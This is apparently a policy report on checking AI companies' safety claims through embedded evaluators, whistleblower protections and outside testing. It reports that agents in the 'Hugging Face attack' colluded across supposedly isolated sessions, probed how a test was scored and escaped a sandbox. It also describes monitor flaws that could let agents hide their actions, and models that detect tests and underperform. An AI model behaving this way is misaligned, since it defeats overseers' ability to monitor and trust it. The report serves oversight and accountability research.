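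Investigators of an incident need access to the logs of what the AI systems did, the security settings at the time, and the staff who responded. With these, they can establish how the incident happened and whether the company's account is complete. But they usually learn only about the incident they are investigating. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents involving a "loss of control".

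### What METR could establish at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigate on site, unpaid. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days, then invited them back twice, for six days in total.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI's test was scored, not to steal the answers. Investigators could hardly have judged that purpose without seeing the agents' reasoning, which OpenAI held.

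Three people could not read all the messages and files, which would have meant getting through about eight a minute for eight hours on each of the six days. So they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output often left out key details or was wrong and overconfident.

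This matters more for the finding about motive, which is less certain than the number of agents involved. Software can count messages reliably, but working out why hundreds of agents acted as they did takes judgement. Greenblatt also admitted that researchers lack good methods for understanding what many AI agents are doing together, so more days on site would have solved only part of the problem.

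In a separate exercise from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Another potentially let coding agents bypass security restrictions and act with all the permissions of the person using them.

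OpenAI received a 61-page report on the exercise, while the public got only a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI said it had since fixed every vulnerability that affected its safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. Letting the same two researchers repeat the attacks would be an easy way to check.

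### The promises of September 2026

The July attack increased the pressure on AI companies to give outsiders access. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow AI development, starting with embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to taking that first step. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment and spoke of "employee-like access".

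Neither man had spelled out what would make such an arrangement credible. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations proposed five requirements in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026):

- Evaluators should be independent. They should control what they write, do no other significant business with AI companies, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
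- Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them make their disagreements known.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak freely to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect critical interests, such as security or customers' privacy, and only for a limited time.
- The company should not be able to punish evaluators for unflattering findings, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding.
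- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff.

OpenAI published its own principles four days later. They give the company time to fix problems before evaluators publish their findings, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security flaw, because attackers could use the details, but there is much less reason to delay a finding that a company broke its own safety rules.

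On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). A company could plausibly claim to honour it while admitting only a few evaluators on narrow terms.

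### What the companies agreed to

Under an arrangement announced on 15 October, Anthropic gave six people from METR nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team has, along with company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the six people's risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four are METR, Apollo, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, and Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, the analysis of what happens inside a model as it works. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms for Apollo, Goodfire and METR at length. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's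 *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) give the evaluators' own accounts.

| Evaluator | Task | Access | Payment | Publication and the company's power to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Analysing risks | Six people with nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's risk team | None | Anthropic cannot veto publication of the risk analysis |
| Apollo, at OpenAI | Finding out whether models covertly undermine their developers' control, over four months | Six people; selected models, code, training data and monitoring records; staff whom OpenAI authorises | – | Two public reports; OpenAI may withhold information on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds, and redact confidential evidence |
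| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | – | Findings as the work progresses, without confidential information |
| METR, at OpenAI | Looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a further test of its monitoring, agreed only provisionally | Saved versions of the model, and training, test and monitoring records from that run | None | Findings without confidential information |
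| Transluce, at OpenAI | Reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | A handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses; selected tests and past transcripts | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices | Its own report; OpenAI may redact non-public information and bars results about internal-only models |

Reinforcement learning trains a model through trial and error, rewarding it when it succeeds. Alignment tests check whether a model does what its developer intends, for example whether it deceives people or cheats to get a higher score.

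OpenAI linked these agreements to the White House accord. Mowshowitz notes that the company did not mention Altman's earlier, much stronger promise, and he reads the omission as a sign that OpenAI may be backing away from that promise. He still welcomes the agreements, since nobody had forced OpenAI to choose credible evaluators or give them useful work.

### How the terms compare with the minimum conditions

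OpenAI's agreements come closest to the Forum's conditions on variety. Its four evaluators have different expertise and will examine different parts of the company's work, so they may not share the same blind spots. At Anthropic, only METR received the access announced in October.

The evaluators differ in how independent they are. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot either. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. This may well make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to auditing, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than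 $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

The November terms allow more transparency than those of the summer exercise. Transluce may tell the public if redactions significantly affected its conclusions, and it will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. It will also give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take complaints directly to that committee. OpenAI may not redact a finding from Apollo's reports merely because it is unfavourable.

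The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious exception. Apollo argued for embedding evaluators on the grounds that some of the worst risks arise before release, and those risks would arise in internal-only models. If Transluce found such a problem, it could tell the board committee but not the public. The Forum would allow OpenAI to redact sensitive details for a time, but not to ban publication about a whole class of models.

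OpenAI's terms fall furthest short on access. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise". He had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the July attack.

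The rules on talking to staff may be the most harmful. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word alone. It has to establish the gap independently, for example from the monitoring records, or get OpenAI to confirm it formally. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The requirement protects OpenAI from rumours, and a careful auditor would look for a second source anyway.

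OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo's evaluators may speak to. Evaluators approached by anyone else must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an engineer can't count on reporting a violation to them in confidence. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can suggest employees to interview. This helps only if Apollo already knows whom to ask.

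OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details, so OpenAI could respond to an unwelcome report by offering less access next time, or none. None of the terms Transluce lists would prevent this, although the Forum's letter calls for protection against retaliation.

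### Confidentiality

AI companies fear that evaluators will take their secrets to a rival, and rivals might hire the people qualified for this work. Companies can reduce this risk in ordinary ways. During the summer exercise at OpenAI, company staff accompanied the evaluators, who worked on devices that never left the building. OpenAI's rules for the new assessments also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

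Publication is harder to reconcile with secrecy. METR spent about 11 weeks examining data from Anthropic and interviewing employees, in an assessment that Anthropic treats as separate from the work of its embedded evaluators. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

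Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining what was speeding up Anthropic's research would help other companies speed up too, and so increase the risks METR was worried about.

McCandlish's argument is reasonable, but Anthropic alone decided which evidence the argument applied to. METR has the right to disclose that important evidence is missing. Readers would then know to be careful, but not whether the missing evidence supports the conclusion. Someone else bound to secrecy, such as a regulator or another evaluator, could read the full version and check whether it does. The OPCW similarly sends each chemical sample to at least two laboratories.

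### Too few evaluators and unreliable tests

Few people can do this work. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have six members each, and the July investigation had three. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord admitted a team of six, they would need 36 evaluators. Finding that many seems achievable, but 36 people could not also examine every smaller developer, or read more than a tiny fraction of what a large company's AI agents write.

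The methods are also immature. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence from Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes making the task more manageable by having developers state specific safety claims for evaluators to try to confirm or refute. One claim Apollo will examine at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which a single clear example would refute.

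Confirming the claim is much harder. Suppose one in 10,000 work sessions contains an attempt, and the evaluators check 3,000 sessions at random. Even if they recognise every attempt they see, they have only about a 26% chance of finding one. They would have to check about 30,000 sessions to raise this to 95%. If they find nothing, their report should state how many sessions they checked and how common attempts could still be.

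Audits of whether a company follows its own rules depend less on new science. If evaluators had access, they could already check records and ask the people involved whether the company ran a test before releasing a model, or told its board about a failure.

### Dependence and pooled funding

An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if it takes no money from the company. It may still be critical, as METR was when it published an unwelcome finding about Anthropic while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Anthropic had chosen to let METR in. Companies that expect worse findings may never invite an evaluator, so the published assessments are not a fair sample of the industry.

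Pooled funding would make evaluators less dependent on the companies they evaluate. Companies would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would use it to pay the evaluators, whatever they found. The cost would be small for companies of this size. If an evaluator costs $500,000 a year including overheads, 36 would cost $18 million a year, or $3 million for each of the six companies. Regular salaries would also attract more people to the work than donations can.

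Paying evaluators from a fund doesn't give them access to a company, though. The Gujarat experiment combined a common fund with random assignment and surprise re-checks, and an AI fund would probably need both. The fund could assign evaluators for several years at a time and send a second team to repeat a sample of the first team's checks.

### What laws require

Anthropic and OpenAI's agreements in the autumn of 2026 were all voluntary. A law could require companies to admit evaluators, which would stop a company from ending an inconvenient assessment by declining to renew it. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. An annual audit is a good way to check whether a company follows its own rules but a poor way to investigate an incident, since the auditors might arrive months later.

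Two California bills focus more on regulating AI auditors than on requiring audits. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. Developers would therefore have a reason to seek the most lenient certifier, unless the state withdrew its approval from lax ones. AB 1405, also from 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and give people a way to report auditors' misconduct, though certification did little to keep auditors honest in Gujarat.

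The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to having qualified independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models. They are exempt if a model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. As long as evaluators are scarce, the second exemption could excuse a company from outside evaluation. The commitment also mainly covers model testing, so a company could meet it without letting anyone examine its internal records or talk to its staff.

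## Insiders who report violations

Unlike embedded evaluators, employees are already inside the company, and some learn of a violation just by doing their jobs. But the company can fire them for reporting it.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

The most detailed evidence on who exposes wrongdoing comes from large American companies. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) tried to establish who first exposed each fraud in a sample drawn from 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004. To exclude frivolous suits, they kept only American companies with at least $750 million in assets, then dropped cases that judges had dismissed or that companies had settled for less than $3 million. After a few more exclusions, they had 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom. The companies almost never admitted wrongdoing when they settled, so strictly speaking these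 are alleged frauds.

The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to find out who started the process that exposed the fraud. This wasn't always the person the press called the whistleblower. In the Enron case, the researchers credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous for exposing the fraud. Share prices fell by about 20% on average around the dates the researchers chose, which suggests that the dates were usually right.

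In 152 of the cases, someone other than the company's own management or board exposed the fraud:

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| News media | 13% |
| Industry regulators, such as those for health or energy | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets | 7% |

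Auditors and the SEC, whose job includes checking companies' accounts, together exposed about as many frauds as employees did. The media's share rises to 24% when frauds that led to larger fines and settlements count for more, probably because journalists gain little from exposing small frauds.

Employees come across evidence at work, whereas a short seller has to search for it. But they often suffer for speaking up. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said the company had dismissed them, pushed them into resigning or significantly changed their duties. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, they did not identify themselves. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way.

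### What the figures leave out

These shares cover only frauds that became public, so they don't show how many frauds each group prevented or how many went undetected. Some employees may also have secretly tipped off a journalist, in which case the study would have credited the newspaper.

The same three economists later estimated, in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, that only about a third of frauds at large public companies come to light in normal times. They studied companies that had to hire new auditors when Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, collapsed in 2002. Investors and journalists also began to examine these companies more closely, and more frauds surfaced there than at similar companies. If Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than the rest, the difference shows how much ordinary scrutiny misses. The true share could be lower than a third, because the extra scrutiny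 presumably missed some frauds too.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members about frauds they have investigated, most of which employees committed against their own employers. Its 2024 survey covered 1,921 cases in 138 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of them, and just over half of those tips came from employees, so employees' tips exposed about 22% of the cases. That is close to the 17% in the American study, even though the frauds were of a different kind. But this survey too leaves out frauds that nobody detected.

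Insiders may matter more for detecting AI violations than for detecting fraud. Analysts and short sellers can study the false accounts that a company publishes when it inflates its profits, but a developer that secretly carries out a forbidden training run needn't publish anything.

### How a reporting scheme works

Employees need a way to report violations that their employer can't block. In 2024, OpenAI employees complained to the SEC that their contracts made them waive their right to whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators. Zonebourse's *Les dénonciateurs d'OpenAI demandent à la SEC d'enquêter sur les accords* relays a Washington Post report on the complaint. SEC rules forbid companies to obstruct employees who want to contact the agency.

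The same year, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. They asked AI companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators (Sherry, *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*). They also asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid former staff to criticise them. One of the 13, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity at risk by refusing to sign such an agreement (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

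Whoever receives a report has to be able to judge it. Under the US False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government, an employee files a lawsuit on the government's behalf, and the court keeps it secret while the Justice Department investigates. The department can then take over the case. If it declines, the employee may continue at his or her own expense, which discourages weak claims.

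The SEC has to sort through whistleblower tips itself. It received nearly 25,000 in the 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. A small AI regulator with a public hotline could also have trouble sorting its tips, and its staff would need to understand technical complaints about training runs.

Protecting insiders from retaliation is the hardest part to get right. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of public companies who reported fraud, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that it led more of them to come forward. Their sample ended only two years after the law passed, so this doesn't prove that protection fails. But a dismissed employee who sues may wait years for a result, and has to show why the company dismissed them. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave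 an unrelated reason, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation.

### What rewards achieve

The evidence for rewards is better. Under the False Claims Act, a successful whistleblower receives 15–30% of the money the government recovers. Such cases are common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% in other industries. Healthcare may differ in other ways, but the gap remained after they adjusted for differences between industries.

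In the study, successful whistleblowers under the False Claims Act received $46.7 million on average. The average excludes everyone who sued and got nothing, and the sample contained only large companies.

A 2007 draft by Dyck and colleagues found that rewards for exposing fraud against the government helped detection without increasing frivolous suits. Rewards may still attract baseless accusations where sending a tip is free. The two people who flooded the SEC were sending tips rather than filing lawsuits.

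The SEC has run its own reward programme since 2010. It pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects in a case, if they exceed $1 million, and lets them report anonymously through a lawyer. According to Scher, it has paid out more than $2 billion. Because rewards are capped at 30%, the rewarded tips must have helped the SEC and other authorities collect at least $6.7 billion.

A reward set as a percentage of the penalty is worth little if the penalty is small. California can fine an AI developer up to $1 million for a violation of its safety law. Even if the state paid 30% of that to the employee who reported it, which it doesn't, the employee would get at most $300,000, far less than Kokotajlo stood to lose. An AI reward scheme would need either much higher penalties or rewards that don't depend on the penalty.

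### The chance that somebody reports

Suppose 50 people know about a violation and each has a 2% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^50 ≈ 64%.

Raising each person's chance of reporting to 5%, for example with a reward, would increase the chance that at least one person reports to 92%. Secrets therefore look hard to keep in a large group, even if almost everyone stays silent.

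But people in one organisation don't decide independently. An employer can choose staff for their loyalty. If half of all secret projects employ only people who would never report, and in the other half each person has a 4% chance of reporting, the average chance is still 2%, but the chance that someone reports a given project falls to about 44%.

Fear also affects everyone at once. If a company dismisses someone who spoke up, and each colleague's chance of reporting then drops from 2% to 0.5%, the chance that at least one of them reports falls to 22%.

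Compartmentalising work, so that each person handles only a small part, reduces the number who know about a violation. An engineer who maintains the network may not know that a training run is forbidden. If only five of the 50 people understand the project, the chance of a report is about 10%. Regulators can partly counter this by telling staff exactly what the rules forbid, so that more of them recognise a violation.

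### Laws for AI employees

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer broke the law. Many of the dangers that worry AI researchers don't involve breaking the law, as Sayidali and colleagues note, so whistleblower laws often don't protect people who report them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further by barring developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no rule. It also protects reports that a company has violated SB 53, for instance by not following its own safety framework. An employee who sues needs to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. This is a good way to address the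 difficulty of proving retaliation. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

The main weakness of SB 53 is that its whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer outside that group who notices a violation may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but not reports of dangers that are legal. SB 53 doesn't protect contractors either.

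*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as letting companies design their own safety practices while the state checks their claims. The state will often need an insider to tell it which claims to check. The public can't yet tell how often insiders do this, because the state's attorney general doesn't have to start publishing yearly totals of their reports until 2027.

The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models, opened an online reporting channel in November 2025. People who work with a model's developer can use it to report violations anonymously, in any official EU language, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The EU's rules against retaliation were due to cover reports about the AI Act from 2 August 2026. These rules will probably do little to protect an engineer in San Francisco, whose dismissal would be a matter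 for American courts.

The US has no federal equivalent. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover current and former employees and contractors throughout the industry. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill would protect reports of security weaknesses, violations of federal law, and failures to respond properly to a specific danger. The bill offers no reward. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and in early November it was still pending. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

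States may not fill the gap. A Utah bill that would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue cleared a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it died in the state Senate after the White House said it opposed the whole bill.

Another federal bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would give people who report chip smuggling 10–30% of the fines that result from their information. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced it in April 2025. Its prospects look worse than those of the Chip Security Act, because it isn't among the four chip bills that *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists as sources of text for the annual defence bill.

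Rewards suit chip smuggling better than they suit most AI violations, because the fines can be large. The Commerce Department can fine an exporter up to twice the value of the transaction, so a $100 million shipment could lead to a $200 million fine and a reward of $20 million to $60 million. Warehouse workers, freight agents and data-centre technicians in several countries might see the chips, and such a sum could tempt any of them to report it. But the government has to collect the fine first, and a shell company that has already disappeared won't pay. A fund that paid a minimum reward for each confirmed diversion would solve this.

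### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on AI safety. They had argued internally against new model designs that would make an AI's reasoning harder for people to read. Investigators had relied on reading an AI's reasoning after the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's contact at OpenAI at the time.

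Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report, traces the dismissals to a leak inquiry. On 1 September, a news site published a story about the design of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest model. Balesni said the company's investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who had examined the attack, of leaking the information. Security staff asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal to delete automatically. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to the site, and the three deny giving confidential information to any outsider.

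Two of them link their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but had given no details. He added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI told Wang she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it.

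OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It maintains that the three researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information, in a statement printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It also told reporters that they did so more than once, that their conduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, and that the use of Signal was not the only reason for the firings.

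The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company is entitled to investigate leaks of its designs, and it can reasonably ask about self-deleting messages to a suspected leaker. But OpenAI has not published what information the three allegedly mishandled, and the three say it never told them in writing. Korbak also calls self-deleting messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. The three feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its work with outside evaluators. It did not, although the November agreements restrict the evaluators' conversations with staff.

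The dismissals may discourage other employees, whatever the real reason for them was. The three wrote in their letter to OpenAI that terminations like theirs were "chilling the open culture" of the company, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He is hardly a neutral witness, but without knowing what the three did wrong, other employees can't tell what is safe to do.

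SB 53 would probably not have protected their conversations with evaluators. It covers reports to the attorney general, to federal authorities and to certain people inside the company, and METR is none of these. Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may talk to auditors. A legislature could also add approved evaluators to the list of protected recipients.

Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI on 29 October, asking it to say by 13 November what the three had shared and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. Their letter, described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), also cites a New York Times report that two other employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing.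 The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, the warning reached people with the power to act, and they decided not to. An outside recipient might have pressed them for a better answer.

Reporting to the government doesn't guarantee insiders protection from retaliation either. In July 2026, Senator Grassley asked Meta about an allegation that it had dismissed two employees who had anonymously helped a Senate inquiry into child safety (Grassley's office, *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks*, 2026).

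### Inside a state that suppresses reports

A government that runs a secret AI project can punish whistleblowers much more severely than by firing them. Scher still expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding such projects. He proposes anonymous reporting channels, rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families, since a government can punish relatives who stay behind. He also proposes that world leaders publicly declare it a serious offence to take part in forbidden research, even under orders.

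The Soviet biological weapons programme is a discouraging precedent. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then secretly expanded its work on them. The programme's main organisation, Biopreparat, employed some 30,000 people. The first senior insider to expose it was Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of its institutes, who defected to Britain during a trip to Paris in 1989, about 15 years after Biopreparat was founded. If each employee had a 2% chance of reporting, about 600 would have come forward. Many employees knew only their own small part of the work, and few could travel abroad. Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992, three years after Pasechnik defected.

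Rewards and asylum can also attract liars. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, who sought asylum in Germany in 1999, told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The US government used his story to justify invading Iraq in 2003, although UN inspectors had visited a site he described and found nothing to support it. He later admitted that he had made the story up. Investigators should therefore check a report of a secret data centre against satellite images and records of chip sales before anyone acts on it.

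Scher also proposes that AI developers regularly submit statements, signed by at least five employees from different divisions, that no forbidden research is under way. An employee who might otherwise keep quiet would then have to lie in writing. Such statements are easy to collect and could work well at a company in a country with independent courts. Scher concedes that they would not work against a highly competent adversary, and a government running a secret project could order people to sign.

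AI itself may reduce the number of insiders. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to advancing the most capable models, so a secret project today would have to recruit from a fairly small group, and colleagues might notice who had left. But he expects AI systems to take over much, perhaps all, of the research. A project that once needed 50 researchers might then need only five, which would reduce the chance of a report, as compartments do.

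## Victims, outside testers and watchdog groups

Some violations leave evidence in a product that anyone can buy and test, so outsiders can find them without an insider's help. For about seven years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that broke the pollution limits. Engineers at West Virginia University caught the violation by testing the cars on public roads.

### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

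Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. American regulators measured these emissions in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers and followed a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised the test from the car's speed, the position of the steering wheel, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It ran the pollution controls properly during the test and cut them back on the road.

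The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned the road tests in 2013 without suspecting fraud. Its staff knew that European diesel cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory, but they expected the American versions to do better because American limits were stricter. The university's engineers fitted portable instruments to a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, drove them around California, and took the Passat to Seattle and back.

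The limit was 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times as much, and the Passat 5 to 20 times as much. The BMW stayed at or below the limit on most routes, so faulty instruments or ordinary driving could hardly explain the Volkswagens' results. Both Volkswagens passed when the engineers tested them on rollers at the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's air regulator.

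The engineers published their results in May 2014. They had found a large discrepancy but not its cause, and they did not accuse Volkswagen of cheating. The company blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and began a recall that December. California's regulator tested repaired cars and found that they still exceeded the limit. The regulator and the EPA then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models unless the company explained the excess emissions. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee disobeyed instructions and told the California regulator that the cars behaved differently under test. The company formally admitted this on 3 September 2015, about 16 months after the engineers published.

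The road tests alone would probably not have produced an admission, because Volkswagen offered an explanation for every measurement until the regulators threatened its sales. But without the road tests, the regulators would have had no reason to doubt cars that kept passing the official test.

### Testing AI models through public access

Anyone with an account can ask a public AI model questions, but testers have less control over the model than the engineers had over the Jetta. The engineers had the whole car, and Volkswagen didn't know where they would drive it. An AI model usually stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can see who is asking, change the model overnight, or give a known tester a different version from the one its customers use.

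The model itself may also recognise a test, even if nobody has programmed it to. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company assesses severe risks, defines three tiers for loss of control. In the lowest tier, a model can understand, if prompted, that someone is evaluating it, and may subtly underperform when told to.

Outside testers can copy the engineers' approach by using ordinary accounts to ask questions that look like everyday work, then comparing the answers with those given to a known test account. Suppose they ask the same 500 questions from each kind of account, and the model gives forbidden help 20 times to the ordinary accounts but only 5 times to the test account. Chance alone would usually produce a gap of less than 10, so a gap of 15 is good evidence that the developer or the model treats the test account differently. It can't show which of them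 is responsible, or whether anyone intended it.

This kind of testing has worked where the testers had a reference copy. In 2024 Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. Eleven gave answers detectably different from those of the original models. Some companies may simply have compressed the model to save money. Outsiders can't make this comparison when a model's weights are secret.

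Developers can also forbid some of these tests in their terms of service and close the accounts of people who run them. Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI companies promise not to punish good-faith safety research. Such a promise would help, but testers would still see only what the company had released. The models that attacked Hugging Face included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI had also switched off the safety filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks.

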